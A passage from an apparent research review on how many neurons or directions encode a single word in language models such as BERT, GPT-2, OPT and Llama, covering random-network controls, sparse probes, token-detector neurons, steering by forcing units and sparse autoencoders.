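Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 100 words, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 75% for a success rate of 67%, and about 55% to 74% for a rate of 65%. These intervals are approximate, partly because the researchers picked 20 of the words by hand. The difference between 48% at 100 neurons and 67% at 250 is probably real, since it is nearly three times its standard error.

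The drop from 67% to 65%, which made 450 neurons look like too many, could easily be due to chance. Both figures come from the same 100 words, so the drop's significance depends on how many words changed from success to failure and how many changed the other way. The strongest case for a real drop is that two words were lost and none gained. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, two changes would go in the same direction half of the time. Baeumel and colleagues also point to a larger drop, from 75% to 68%, in the share of targets among the nearest 20. That drop would be significant if seven words were lost and none gained, but not if many words changed in both directions.

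There is a more basic objection to taking such a drop as a sign of too many neurons. The 450 most relevant neurons for a word include the 250 most relevant, so the larger group contains all the information in the smaller one. Yet the search found at least two words with 250 neurons that it did not find with 450. Either the added neurons led the search away from the word, or it started from a worse random point. The success rate therefore cannot directly measure whether a group contains enough information.

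Recovery can peak at a certain number of neurons even when the neurons are random and belong to no word. So a decline as more neurons are added does not show that the added neurons fall outside the word's cluster, unless neurons without a learned code behave differently.

### Controls that would help

The most useful control would be to repeat the experiment on an untrained BERT. In comparable tests in other areas, random networks have often done surprisingly well. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) used gradient descent to reconstruct images from the activations of VGG, an image classifier. The reconstructions were better when the network had random weights than when it was trained, especially for higher layers. The main experiments used the best of several sets of random weights for each layer, but random weights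 also did better than trained ones without this selection.

*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports the same pattern with a different method, training a second network to turn activations back into images. The suggested reason is that a trained classifier may discard details that don't help with classification, while a random network keeps them, so recovering an input can become harder as a network learns. Both studies reconstructed images from the activations of whole layers, so they don't show what would happen with a few hundred selected neurons in BERT.

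The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues points the same way for language models. It covers randomly initialised models as well as trained ones, so a hidden state can identify a word before the model has learned anything. (The proof is for GPT-type models and does not cover BERT.)

Sparse autoencoders can find latents that seem to stand for single words even in language models with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and they measured how well the descriptions predicted where the latents would be active. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, although the gap was larger in small models. Latents from random models tended to respond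 to only one or a few tokens, while those from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Specificity to a word may therefore come directly from the input embeddings, and training may make it less common.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed some of its components at random values, or kept them close to their starting values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour. A method can therefore pass the usual tests without finding the features the model uses.

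One of the variants that Heap and colleagues used would suit BERT particularly well. They kept the trained embeddings and replaced the other weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In BERT, this would preserve the vocabulary's shared direction and the similarities between words while removing everything the layers had learned. If groups of 250 neurons in this model also recovered about two thirds of the target words, the original result would be little evidence of learned codes. If they almost never did, training would be responsible for at least part of the original result.

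*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparisons with random networks should be standard. The title refers to a study in which a routine analysis of brain scans found signs of social cognition in a dead salmon. In a similar demonstration, the paper shows that the activations of a completely random BERT on 300 film reviews correlated with whether the reviews were positive, and that a simple classifier using those activations did better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but it would not remove some findings that are well above chance yet no stronger than in a random network. The paper also recommends comparisons with partly trained models and with models in which only some layers are random, which could show when and where a code for words develops.

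A search on 250 neurons chosen at random from the trained BERT should almost never end at "crowd", but those neurons could still contain plenty of information about the word. In image networks, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that a classifier reading a random 20% of the neurons in a late layer came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with the whole layer on a task with ten categories. Tasks with more categories tended to need more neurons. Similarly, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, report that removing a random half of the numbers in a text's embedding lowered performance by less than 10% across 26 tasks.

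If random groups of neurons in BERT were nearly as informative about "crowd" as the selected groups, the selected neurons would differ from the others mainly in being highly active for the word. One could also replace part of each selected group with random neurons and measure how quickly recovery declines. A gradual decline would suggest that no particular neurons are essential for recovering the word.

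Using words in context would make the selection less dependent on a single input. Researchers could choose the neurons most active for "crowd" in one set of sentences and run the search in different sentences. They could then see whether BERT uses the same neurons for a crowd at a concert and for the verb in "crowd out". But the geometric circularity would remain, because the vector at the word's position starts from the same embedding in every sentence. Random neurons that point towards that embedding would tend to pass the test too, so the experiment would also need a version with random weights.

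## The fewest neurons that identify or produce a word

In the BERT experiment, gradient ascent almost never recovered the target word from ten neurons, but identifying or producing a word may take fewer neurons. Researchers who read neurons directly have distinguished a phrase from nearly all other text using three neurons, and others have made a model write about a word's meaning by setting 50 to 100. Both numbers are far below 250 to 450, but they measure different things and mostly involve units other than the MLP output coordinates that Baeumel and colleagues used.

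### Sparse probes

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's activations to predict something about the input, such as whether the current word is a verb. An ordinary probe reads a whole layer, so it can show that the information is there but not how few neurons would be enough. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limited the probe to k neurons and then lowered k. The study tested more than 100 features of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and counted only MLP activations as neurons.

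A sparse probe computes a weighted sum of the k activations,

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b

and answers "yes" if s is positive. Fitting the weights is easy, but choosing the neurons is hard. One layer of the model with a billion parameters has 8,192 neurons, which form about 34 million pairs and 92 billion triples. The simplest shortcut ranks the neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature. Another trains a probe on many neurons and ranks them by the size of their weights. A third uses an optimisation method that can prove it has found the best group, although Gurnee and colleagues gave it only 50 preselected neurons and stopped it after a minute.

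They then tested each probe on text it had not seen. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual occurrences it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows average scores over all models and features, using the best layer for each.

| Neurons read | Random choice | Difference in averages | Weights in a larger probe | Optimal search |
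|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.902 |

One well-chosen neuron does most of the work, and seven more add only 0.06 to 0.09. Random neurons do surprisingly well too. A probe that always answered "yes" would score 0.33 if one example in five had the feature, a typical share in these datasets. (The random neurons may not have been entirely random, because the researchers first narrowed each layer down to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in averages.)

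The count also depends on how one ranks the neurons. To reach a score of 0.89, a probe needs eight neurons ranked by the difference in averages, but only five ranked by their weights in a larger probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2022) had warned against a related mistake, confusing the quality of a ranking with the quality of the classifier that uses it. A strong classifier can score well even with badly chosen neurons, so a fair comparison of rankings must use the same classifier throughout. A probe may also fail with k neurons because they were badly chosen or because its classifier is weak, so its failure does not prove that no group of k would work.

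### Compound words

Words that span several tokens are a good test case, because no single embedding contains them. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is hard to guess from "social" and "security". Gurnee and colleagues picked 21 such compounds, including "prime factors", "living room" and "blood pressure". For each, they collected 2,000 short passages that end in the compound, 4,000 that end in its first word and a different second word, and 4,000 that end in a different first word and its second word. A probe for "social security" therefore had to distinguish it from phrases like "social media" and "national security".

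For every compound, they found many single neurons that passed this test almost perfectly. But across 300 million tokens of general text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", apparently the start of "International Covenant".

The test missed this because it contained hardly any other phrases. Suppose a neuron is active for every "social security" and for one in 10,000 other tokens. It would make almost no errors on the test passages. But if the phrase occurs once per million tokens in ordinary text, the neuron would be active for about 100 other tokens for every "social security". Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 score above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations.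 Most of the others were for section titles.

The texts that activate a neuron most can mislead readers about what else it responds to. For the "prime factors" neuron, 16 of the top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who read only these examples would think the neuron responds to German words about beauty and miss everything else that activates it. Bolukbasi and colleagues described such "interpretability illusions" in BERT in 2021.

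Counts of meanings per neuron in newer models probably have the same bias. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to describe the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, break the description into simple conditions and group the conditions by meaning. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The method considers only strong activations, so the true numbers could be much higher if weaker responses to other words were included.

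A small group of neurons could identify a phrase more reliably than a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues examined three neurons in the same layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for almost any other text.

### Why adding up polysemantic neurons works

The three neurons all respond to "social security" but share few other phrases. If each had an activation of 1 for every phrase it responds to, and no phrase except "social security" activated more than one of them, their activations would sum to 3 for "social security" and to 0 or 1 for any other phrase. A later neuron with a threshold of 2 could then identify "social security" without error.

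A layer of 8,192 neurons can form about 11 million groups of three in which no two groups share more than one neuron. If each group represented a phrase, each neuron would serve 4,095 phrases, and three neurons would still be enough to identify any of them. A real layer could not get near this limit because it has noise and activations of different strengths, but common phrases still do not need their own neurons.

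The scheme depends on only one phrase being present at a time, because three other phrases that each activated one of the neurons would also produce a total of 3. This can't happen at a single token, since the text that ends there can't be both "social security" and "prime factors". Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. The first occurs when a different feature is present instead of the one being detected, and a threshold can separate the two. The second, which two-word phrases avoid, occurs when several features are present at once and is much harder to handle.

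They also show that any number n of mutually exclusive features fits into just two dimensions. The features lie at equal distances around a circle of radius α. To test for a feature, the network multiplies the current point by that feature's point (as a dot product), adds a negative number b, and replaces any negative result with zero. The test gives 1 for the right feature and 0 for all the others if

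α²[1 − cos(2π/n)] = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

For eight words, α is about 1.85 and b is about −2.41. If two words two steps apart on the circle are present together, their points add up. The tests for those two words still give 1 each, but the test for the word between them gives 2.41, so the network would detect a word that is absent more strongly than the two that are present.

This construction needs one test neuron per feature, so it explains how a few dimensions can store many features, but not how a few neurons can compute them. If a model uses this construction, the weights and the negative b must both become large as n grows. In the Pythia models, this pattern was much stronger in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues think the network joins tokens into words and phrases.

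Features that can occur alongside anything else are less suited to sharing neurons. One example is whether a text is in French, and the evidence for this builds up over many tokens. For such features, the researchers found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seem to respond to little else.

### Superposition or composition

When a probe fails with one neuron and succeeds with three, the layer may be using superposition, which means representing more features than it has neurons, or the feature may be a combination of others, like "pit" in the three-neuron code. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer. A model might have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, each with a clear meaning, and a probe would need all three.

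The feature may also be a collection of alternatives. A probe for athletes might need one neuron for baseball players, another for basketball players, and so on. This case is easy to recognise because each athlete activates only one of the neurons. With the living female footballer, by contrast, all three neurons are active together, as they would be for a phrase in superposition.

One way to tell the two apart is to check what else activates each neuron. If the neurons respond to footballers, women and living people in general, the feature is a combination. If they respond to unrelated phrases, as the compound-word neurons do, superposition is more likely. A large model also has far more names and phrases to recognise than neurons.

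Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the compound-word neurons looked polysemantic only because the features point in directions that do not match the neurons. They compared the 50 best neurons for each compound with the 50 best directions from a random set. The neurons separated the compounds better, so the neuron axes do seem to matter. Typically, one to five neurons stood out, but many others still did well. The model may use more of them than a probe needs, because a larger group keeps the signal for the correct phrase further above the interference from other phrases.

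### Neurons for single tokens

A model's need for neurons that detect a single token is less obvious, because the embedding already identifies the token. Gurnee and colleagues gave this as a likely reason why their sparse probes did badly on prefixes and suffixes, although probes that read many neurons did fairly well. Other models, however, have thousands of neurons that respond to single words.

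In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) looked for neurons that detect specific tokens in OPT, a family of GPT-type models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The MLPs in OPT use ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero. They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and each of those tokens activated it at least 95% of the time it appeared.

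The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, or about 0.2% of its 2.4 million MLP activations. Most respond to variants of one word. Voita and colleagues show one neuron that detects "weather" with or without a capital letter or leading space, and another that detects "school", "schools" and "schooling". Such a neuron is close to a local code for a word, but not for a token, because it responds to several tokens.

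Together, the 5,351 detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary. No layer covers more than about 1,500, but each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it do not. Each detector covers at most five tokens, so there are at most 26,755 detector-token pairs, or fewer than three detectors per covered token on average. A covered token may also activate many other neurons.

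Larger models have more detectors, and the detectors are distributed differently across layers. In models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the number per layer rises and then falls with depth. Models with 13 billion or more already have many in the first layer. Voita and colleagues concentrated on the first half of each model, where neurons are active least often. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on over 20 million tokens of text.

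More than 80% of the detectors push against the tokens they detect. For example, when the "weather" neuron is active, the vector it adds to the residual stream makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word, but points away from "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current word as it prepares to predict the next one. A neuron that identifies a word perfectly may therefore help remove that word after the embedding has supplied it.

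The 350-million-parameter OPT model lacks the inactive neurons and sparse responses to tokens found in the others. Like BERT but unlike the other OPT models, it normalises the residual stream after attention and the MLP instead of before. If the order of normalisation is the cause, BERT may have few token detectors, and results from most GPT-type models would be a poor guide to it. However, this evidence comes from only one model, and BERT also differs from OPT in its training task and nonlinear function.

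### Duplicate neurons

Neurons for single words also appear in several separately trained GPT-2 models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if the average of these correlations was at least 0.5 higher than the best correlation with randomly mixed neurons. Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 met this threshold.

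The researchers found that the most common type of universal neuron responds to one particular word or part of a word. Neurons of this type are mainly in the first two layers, and many have near-duplicates in the same model. The duplicates can differ in how they respond to variants of the word, such as one without a space in front. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. The researchers suggest that the early layers add details that don't fit in the embedding.

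Minimum counts are misleading when several neurons carry the same information about a word, as with "sofa". A probe used to find the smallest group will select one of these neurons and leave out the rest. To find the others, researchers have to remove the selected neuron and repeat the search until the probe's scores drop.

Some neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 affect which word the model predicts next, but those that Gurnee and colleagues describe act on sets of tokens rather than single tokens. One neuron raises the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Others lower the probability of a set, and they tend to be active when a token from that set actually comes next. Several neurons often affect the same set, perhaps because a combined estimate is more reliable than any single one. To produce "1970" and not "1971", the model would have to combine the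 year neuron with others.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. These neurons appear early, and more than 80% of them are still universal at the next stage. Removing them makes the models' predictions clearly worse, and those in the first layer have a disproportionate effect on the output. This makes it less likely that the early word neurons are a by-product that the model doesn't use, although the result covers universal neurons in general, not just word neurons.

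### One coordinate or many in BERT

BERT has both concentrated and widely spread codes, at least for grammar. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, worked in the opposite direction from a probe. Their method uses features of sentences to predict how far apart the sentences are in BERT. It takes pairs of sentences and gives each feature f a weight w_f, so that

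distance² ≈ sum of w_f over all features in which the two sentences differ

For example, suppose tense has a weight of 1, and the difference between a question and a statement has a weight of 4. The predicted squared distance is 1 between two sentences that differ only in tense, and 5 between two that differ in both features. The fitted weights measure how much each feature contributes to the distances.

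In the same study, ordinary probes could read the most important features almost perfectly from every layer, so their scores did not show where BERT gives a feature more or less weight.

Jalouzot and colleagues fitted the model to the distances over all 768 coordinates of a layer, and also to each coordinate separately. They used the vector at the special marker in front of the sentence, so their units are residual stream coordinates. A coordinate that encoded the features as well as the whole layer should give an equally good fit. Most coordinates gave a much worse fit, especially from layer 4 onward, but a growing number of exceptions came close to the whole layer. When they added coordinates in order of how well each fitted individually, the fit was best with between 10 and 100 of the 768.

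A later analysis by Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), under the same title, sorted all 768 coordinates of layer 5 into six groups by the features they reflect. All 258 coordinates in the largest group mainly distinguish questions from statements. In the second group, 130 of 136 mainly reflect tense, and in another, 95 of 101 mainly reflect whether the subject is animate. The groups for verb frequency (71 of 126) and subject gender (11 of 20) are less uniform. Layer 5 seems to be the clearest case, since the 2024 analysis found only one specialised group in each of layers 6 to 12, with all other coordinates in a mixed group.

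These are properties of sentences, so they don't give a number of neurons per word. But they suggest how a word might activate hundreds of coordinates without having any of its own. If BERT represents a verb partly by its tense and frequency, and each of these involves more than 100 coordinates, a few such properties would add up to the group sizes in Baeumel and colleagues' experiment. Other verbs with the same properties would use the same coordinates.

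### Units that detect a word sense

Testing whether the neurons that respond to a word can also make a model produce it requires changing their activations. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) first looked for units that detect a word in a given sense, such as "lead" as a metal, and then forced those units to activate.

They tested 1,344 word senses. For each sense, they collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences that use the word in that sense, and a similar range of sentences without the word. For each unit, they ranked the sentences by the unit's highest value in each sentence and computed the average precision, which is 1 if all the sentences with the word come first. The units are the outputs of four sets of weights in every layer, two in attention and two in the MLP. The two MLP sets produce its hidden units, measured just before the nonlinear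 function, and its output coordinates.

In the large version of RoBERTa, which closely resembles BERT but was trained differently, seven of the 221,184 units had an average precision of at least 0.95 for a typical word sense. Each unit reaches this score alone, so one is enough to identify the sense, and seven is the number of alternatives. The test was fairly easy, since a unit could pass by detecting the word in any sense. When the other sentences contained the same word with a different meaning, many of the 297 cases had no good unit.

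At a stricter threshold of 0.997, BERT-base had a suitable unit for only 14 of the 1,344 word senses, compared with 197 in the large RoBERTa. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' finding that single neurons in BERT rarely represent words, although the threshold is so high that a useful detector could easily fall below it.

In the large version of GPT-2, the MLPs' hidden units detected more than ten times as many word senses as their output coordinates did. There are four times as many hidden units, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. The BERT experiment used output coordinates, which may therefore be among the units least likely to specialise in a word.

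The units for different words overlap heavily beyond the best few. Suau and colleagues compared the top 1% of units for each word sense, about 2,200 in the large RoBERTa. "Chair" as a seat and "table" as furniture share nearly 1,400 of these. "Chair" as a professorship shares more with "fellow" and "director".

### Forcing a word into the text

To make the large GPT-2 write about something, Suau and colleagues set the k best units to the values they typically have when the word is present, regardless of the input. They did this with the units for "bird" and gave the model the opening "Once upon a time". With 40 units, the continuation was about treasure and a horse. With 60, it mentioned house sparrows, and with 80, it described ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings". With 200, the text broke down into repetitions of "bird". For "lead", 50 units for the sense of being ahead in a race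 produced a sentence about a podium, and 100 units for the metal produced one about nickel, zinc and copper.

These are single samples, so they show only roughly where the effect begins. Sixty units are about 0.015% of the model's 414,720 units of this kind. The results also show that the units carry a meaning and not just a spelling, since neither sample for "lead" contained the word itself.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, measured the effect more precisely with pronouns. They gave GPT-2 medium 1,037 openings about people in various occupations, such as "The nurse said that", and forced units for "man" or "woman" on until "he" and "she" were equally likely to follow. This took a median of about 4 units for "man" and 15 for "woman".

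The number of units needed varied with the opening. Balancing the pronouns by forcing on units for "man" took more than 20 units in 16 openings, 15 of which were about nurses. For "woman", openings about warriors and priests were among the hardest to balance. The more strongly GPT-2 favoured one pronoun beforehand, the more units it took to balance them, with correlations of about 0.8 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man". So the number of units needed to control the output depends on both the word and how strongly the context favours a different one.

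Suau and colleagues checked their choice of units by forcing other groups of 30 units on. The top 30 had the largest effect, and groups further down the ranking generally had less, though some around rank 100 did better than expected. They had ranked each unit individually, so a smaller group of units that work well together might have the same effect.

Setting the units to zero did not remove the concept from the text. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found that silencing single neurons in Pythia that respond to a person's gender or occupation hardly affected the model's answers about these facts. Both results could mean that other neurons carry the same information, or that the silenced neurons respond to something the model has already computed elsewhere. If the first explanation is right, a few neurons may be enough to make the model produce a word, but preventing the word would require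 silencing many more.

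## How the choice of unit changes the count

The low counts from probing came from MLP activations, while the estimate of 250 to 450 neurons for BERT came from MLP output coordinates. Switching between these units can change the count a lot, even if the network and its information stay the same. Researchers also disagree about whether to count neurons or directions that run across many neurons.

### One word on two sets of axes

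Suppose a network has two neurons. The first is 1 if the current word is "sofa" and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 inside a quotation and 0 otherwise. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the activity (x, y) into

((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2)

| Input | Original neurons | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| "sofa", not quoted | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| "sofa", quoted | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| another word, not quoted | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
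| another word, quoted | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

Before the rotation, the first neuron alone identifies "sofa". Afterwards, the first number is 0 for both a quoted "sofa" and any unquoted word other than "sofa", and the second is 0.71 for both an unquoted "sofa" and any quoted word other than "sofa". Identifying "sofa" now requires adding the two numbers and dividing by √2, which gives 1 for "sofa" and 0 for every other word. The rotation preserved all the information and the distances between inputs, but the count of numbers needed to identify "sofa" rose from one to two.

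The effect is much larger in 768 dimensions. If one axis stands for "sofa" and we rotate the space at random, the direction for "sofa" gets a non-zero entry on practically every new axis, with a typical size of 0.036. The largest 95 or so entries account for half of the direction's squared length, and the largest 340 or so account for 90%. A count of several hundred can therefore come from a single direction described with unsuitable axes.

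### Keeping some units and averaging out the rest

Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of unit matters in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than BERT. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for how a model does a task. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should score "have" higher than "has". The score m is the difference between the model's logits for the two verbs. A logit is the raw score of a possible next token before the model turns scores into probabilities.

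To test a circuit C, they let its units run normally and set all other units of the same type to their average values. They then computed

faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m_M − m_0)

Here m_C is the score with only the circuit running, m_M is the score of the intact model, and m_0 is the score with every unit set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units set to their averages and everything else running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

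Suppose the intact model scores the correct verb 5 points above the wrong one, and averaging out every unit reduces that gap to 1 point. If the gap is 4.8 points with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. If the gap is 1.2 points without the circuit, its completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

The second measure detects missing duplicates. In the redundant code with 300 "sofa" neurons, a circuit with only one of them could be perfectly faithful, but its completeness would be close to 1 because the other 299 could do the task without it. A circuit that does well on both measures is large enough to do the task and includes most of the backups the model could use.

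### A hundredfold difference in Llama

Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on the verb score and took the top k. They estimated each unit's effect by multiplying the difference in its activation between paired sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", by an estimate of how strongly the score depends on the unit. They chose the units using 300 pairs per sentence type and tested them on 40 others.

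They first estimated this dependence with integrated gradients, a standard method that averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. With this method, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that performed equally well. The effects of MLP activations are more uneven, with more units that have large effects, so a small selection captures more of the total. The gap was about as large in Gemma 2 2B.

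A different method, RelP, produced even smaller circuits. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed at their values for the current input, which makes the effects easier to trace. With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP activations were almost perfectly faithful and complete, though the model has 458,752 MLP activations at each token position. Arora and colleagues count a unit separately at each position, so the circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. RelP also made circuits of MLP outputs more faithful, so the factor of 100 depends partly on how one ranks the units.

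Since the BERT experiment used MLP outputs, its estimate of 250 to 450 may be far too high as a count of neurons in the strict sense. Dividing it by 100 does not reliably show that a word takes three or four neurons, because that factor comes from a different model and from an experiment that measured control over the model's output instead of recovery of an input.

Agreement is also much simpler than word identity, since distinguishing singular from plural takes one bit of information, while picking one of BERT's 30,522 tokens takes almost 15. The ranking can also exclude neurons that identify words. A neuron that responded equally to "parent" and "parents" and to nothing else would detect the word well, but its activation would not differ between the paired sentences, so it would score zero and be left out of the circuit.

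### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A second experiment by Arora and colleagues comes closer to single words. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had an estimated effect above a threshold. Using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, the researchers picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them by hand into six clusters:

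| Cluster | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| State | 6 | the word in English or several languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | the word in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts that involve capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words that end in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in one cluster at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "State", and the new answers matched the roles they had assigned to the clusters. For example, when they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

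Changing the activation of only one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the 50 questions.

The clusters are small, but their sizes don't show how many neurons encode each word. The researchers chose neurons with clear descriptions from a group more than ten times as large, and they showed each cluster's result for one strength of intervention. The neurons are also not specific to the words. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, according to its description, and neither would be a good way to tell whether a text mentions Dallas. They can still help control the answer because the question needs only the state, and Houston is also in Texas.

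### Are the residual stream's axes arbitrary?

MLP outputs and the residual stream share the same axes because each layer adds the two vectors entry by entry. If these axes were completely arbitrary, selecting individual coordinates would be no better than selecting random directions. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 12 models from six families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 but not BERT.

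The researchers paired inputs with targets, such as how pleasant people find a word's meaning. They used part of the data to find the single coordinate whose values correlated best with the target, then measured its correlation on the rest. They repeated this after rotating the axes at random, and again after training a rotation to make the correlations as high as possible. The random rotation would make no difference if the axes were arbitrary, and the trained rotation would bring no improvement if every target already had its own axis.

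One set of inputs consisted of 13,372 words, each placed in a short phrase about its meaning. People had rated these words on six senses, such as sight and smell, and on three emotional qualities: how pleasant, arousing and controllable their meanings feel. "Panic", for instance, scores high on arousal and low on the other two.

The original axes did slightly better than random ones. Their average correlation was 0.054 higher for the sensory ratings, with an advantage in 11 of the 12 models, and 0.032 higher for the emotional ratings, with an advantage in 9. The trained rotation did far better than the original axes in every model and reached an average correlation of about 0.6 for both sets of ratings. When de Varda and colleagues compared models with one another, using 627 sentences, the original axes reached 0.27 and random ones 0.25, and the original axes were ahead in all 12 comparisons.

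A word's position along these axes is therefore not quite arbitrary, but most of the structure lies in other directions. However, the ratings measure properties that thousands of words share, and the study had only 23 such targets, including grammatical ones. A space with 768 or more dimensions has enough axes for each target to have its own, and one rotation worked almost as well for all of them as separate rotations did. No rotation could give every word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands its own axis.

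The original axes also let a probe read information from fewer coordinates. De Varda and colleagues trained linear probes on all the coordinates and measured the kurtosis of the probes' weights, which is high if most weights are close to zero and a few are very large. In every model, the kurtosis was higher with the original axes than with random rotations. So even in the residual stream, a count along the original axes will tend to be somewhat lower than one along random axes.

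Most of this advantage comes from training. In five Pythia models with random initial weights, the original axes were on average only 0.003 better than random ones, which could be due to chance. By the end of training, the gap had grown to 0.014, with much of the increase coming late. De Varda and colleagues suggest that some coordinates get most of their input from a few MLP neurons and come to respond to the same things.

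One could test the BERT experiment in a similar way by randomly rotating the 768 output coordinates of each layer before choosing the 250 most relevant for "crowd", and then running the same search. If the search recovered the word about as often from the rotated coordinates, we would learn little from the original result about BERT's own coordinates.

### Counting directions instead of neurons

If most of the structure lies off the axes, it makes sense to look for better directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by approximating each activation vector x as

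x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is the strength of the corresponding latent. The vector b is a fixed offset. A small network computes the strengths:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Training adjusts b and all the dᵢ, eᵢ and cᵢ to keep the following sum low:

(squared error of the approximation) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term penalises using many latents at once. Suppose "sofa" produces the activity (1.2, 1.6) in two neurons. With one latent per neuron, the strengths would be 1.2 and 1.6, and the penalty would be 2.8λ. A single latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs a strength of only 2, so its penalty is 2λ. Training will tend to produce the single latent if the word is common enough. The count for "sofa" is then two neurons but only one latent.

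In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP activations. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds in a similar way. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent's responds to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. The latent's direction has an entry for each of the 512 neurons. Of these entries, 27 have a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three with the greatest magnitude are negative.

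A random direction in 512 dimensions would have only about 12 entries that large. The latent is therefore spread over many neurons, but less evenly than a random direction. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, came to a similar conclusion about latents in general. A single neuron explained about 4% of them well, and two to ten neurons explained another 4%. The other 92% involved many neurons, although the neuron axes still stood out statistically.

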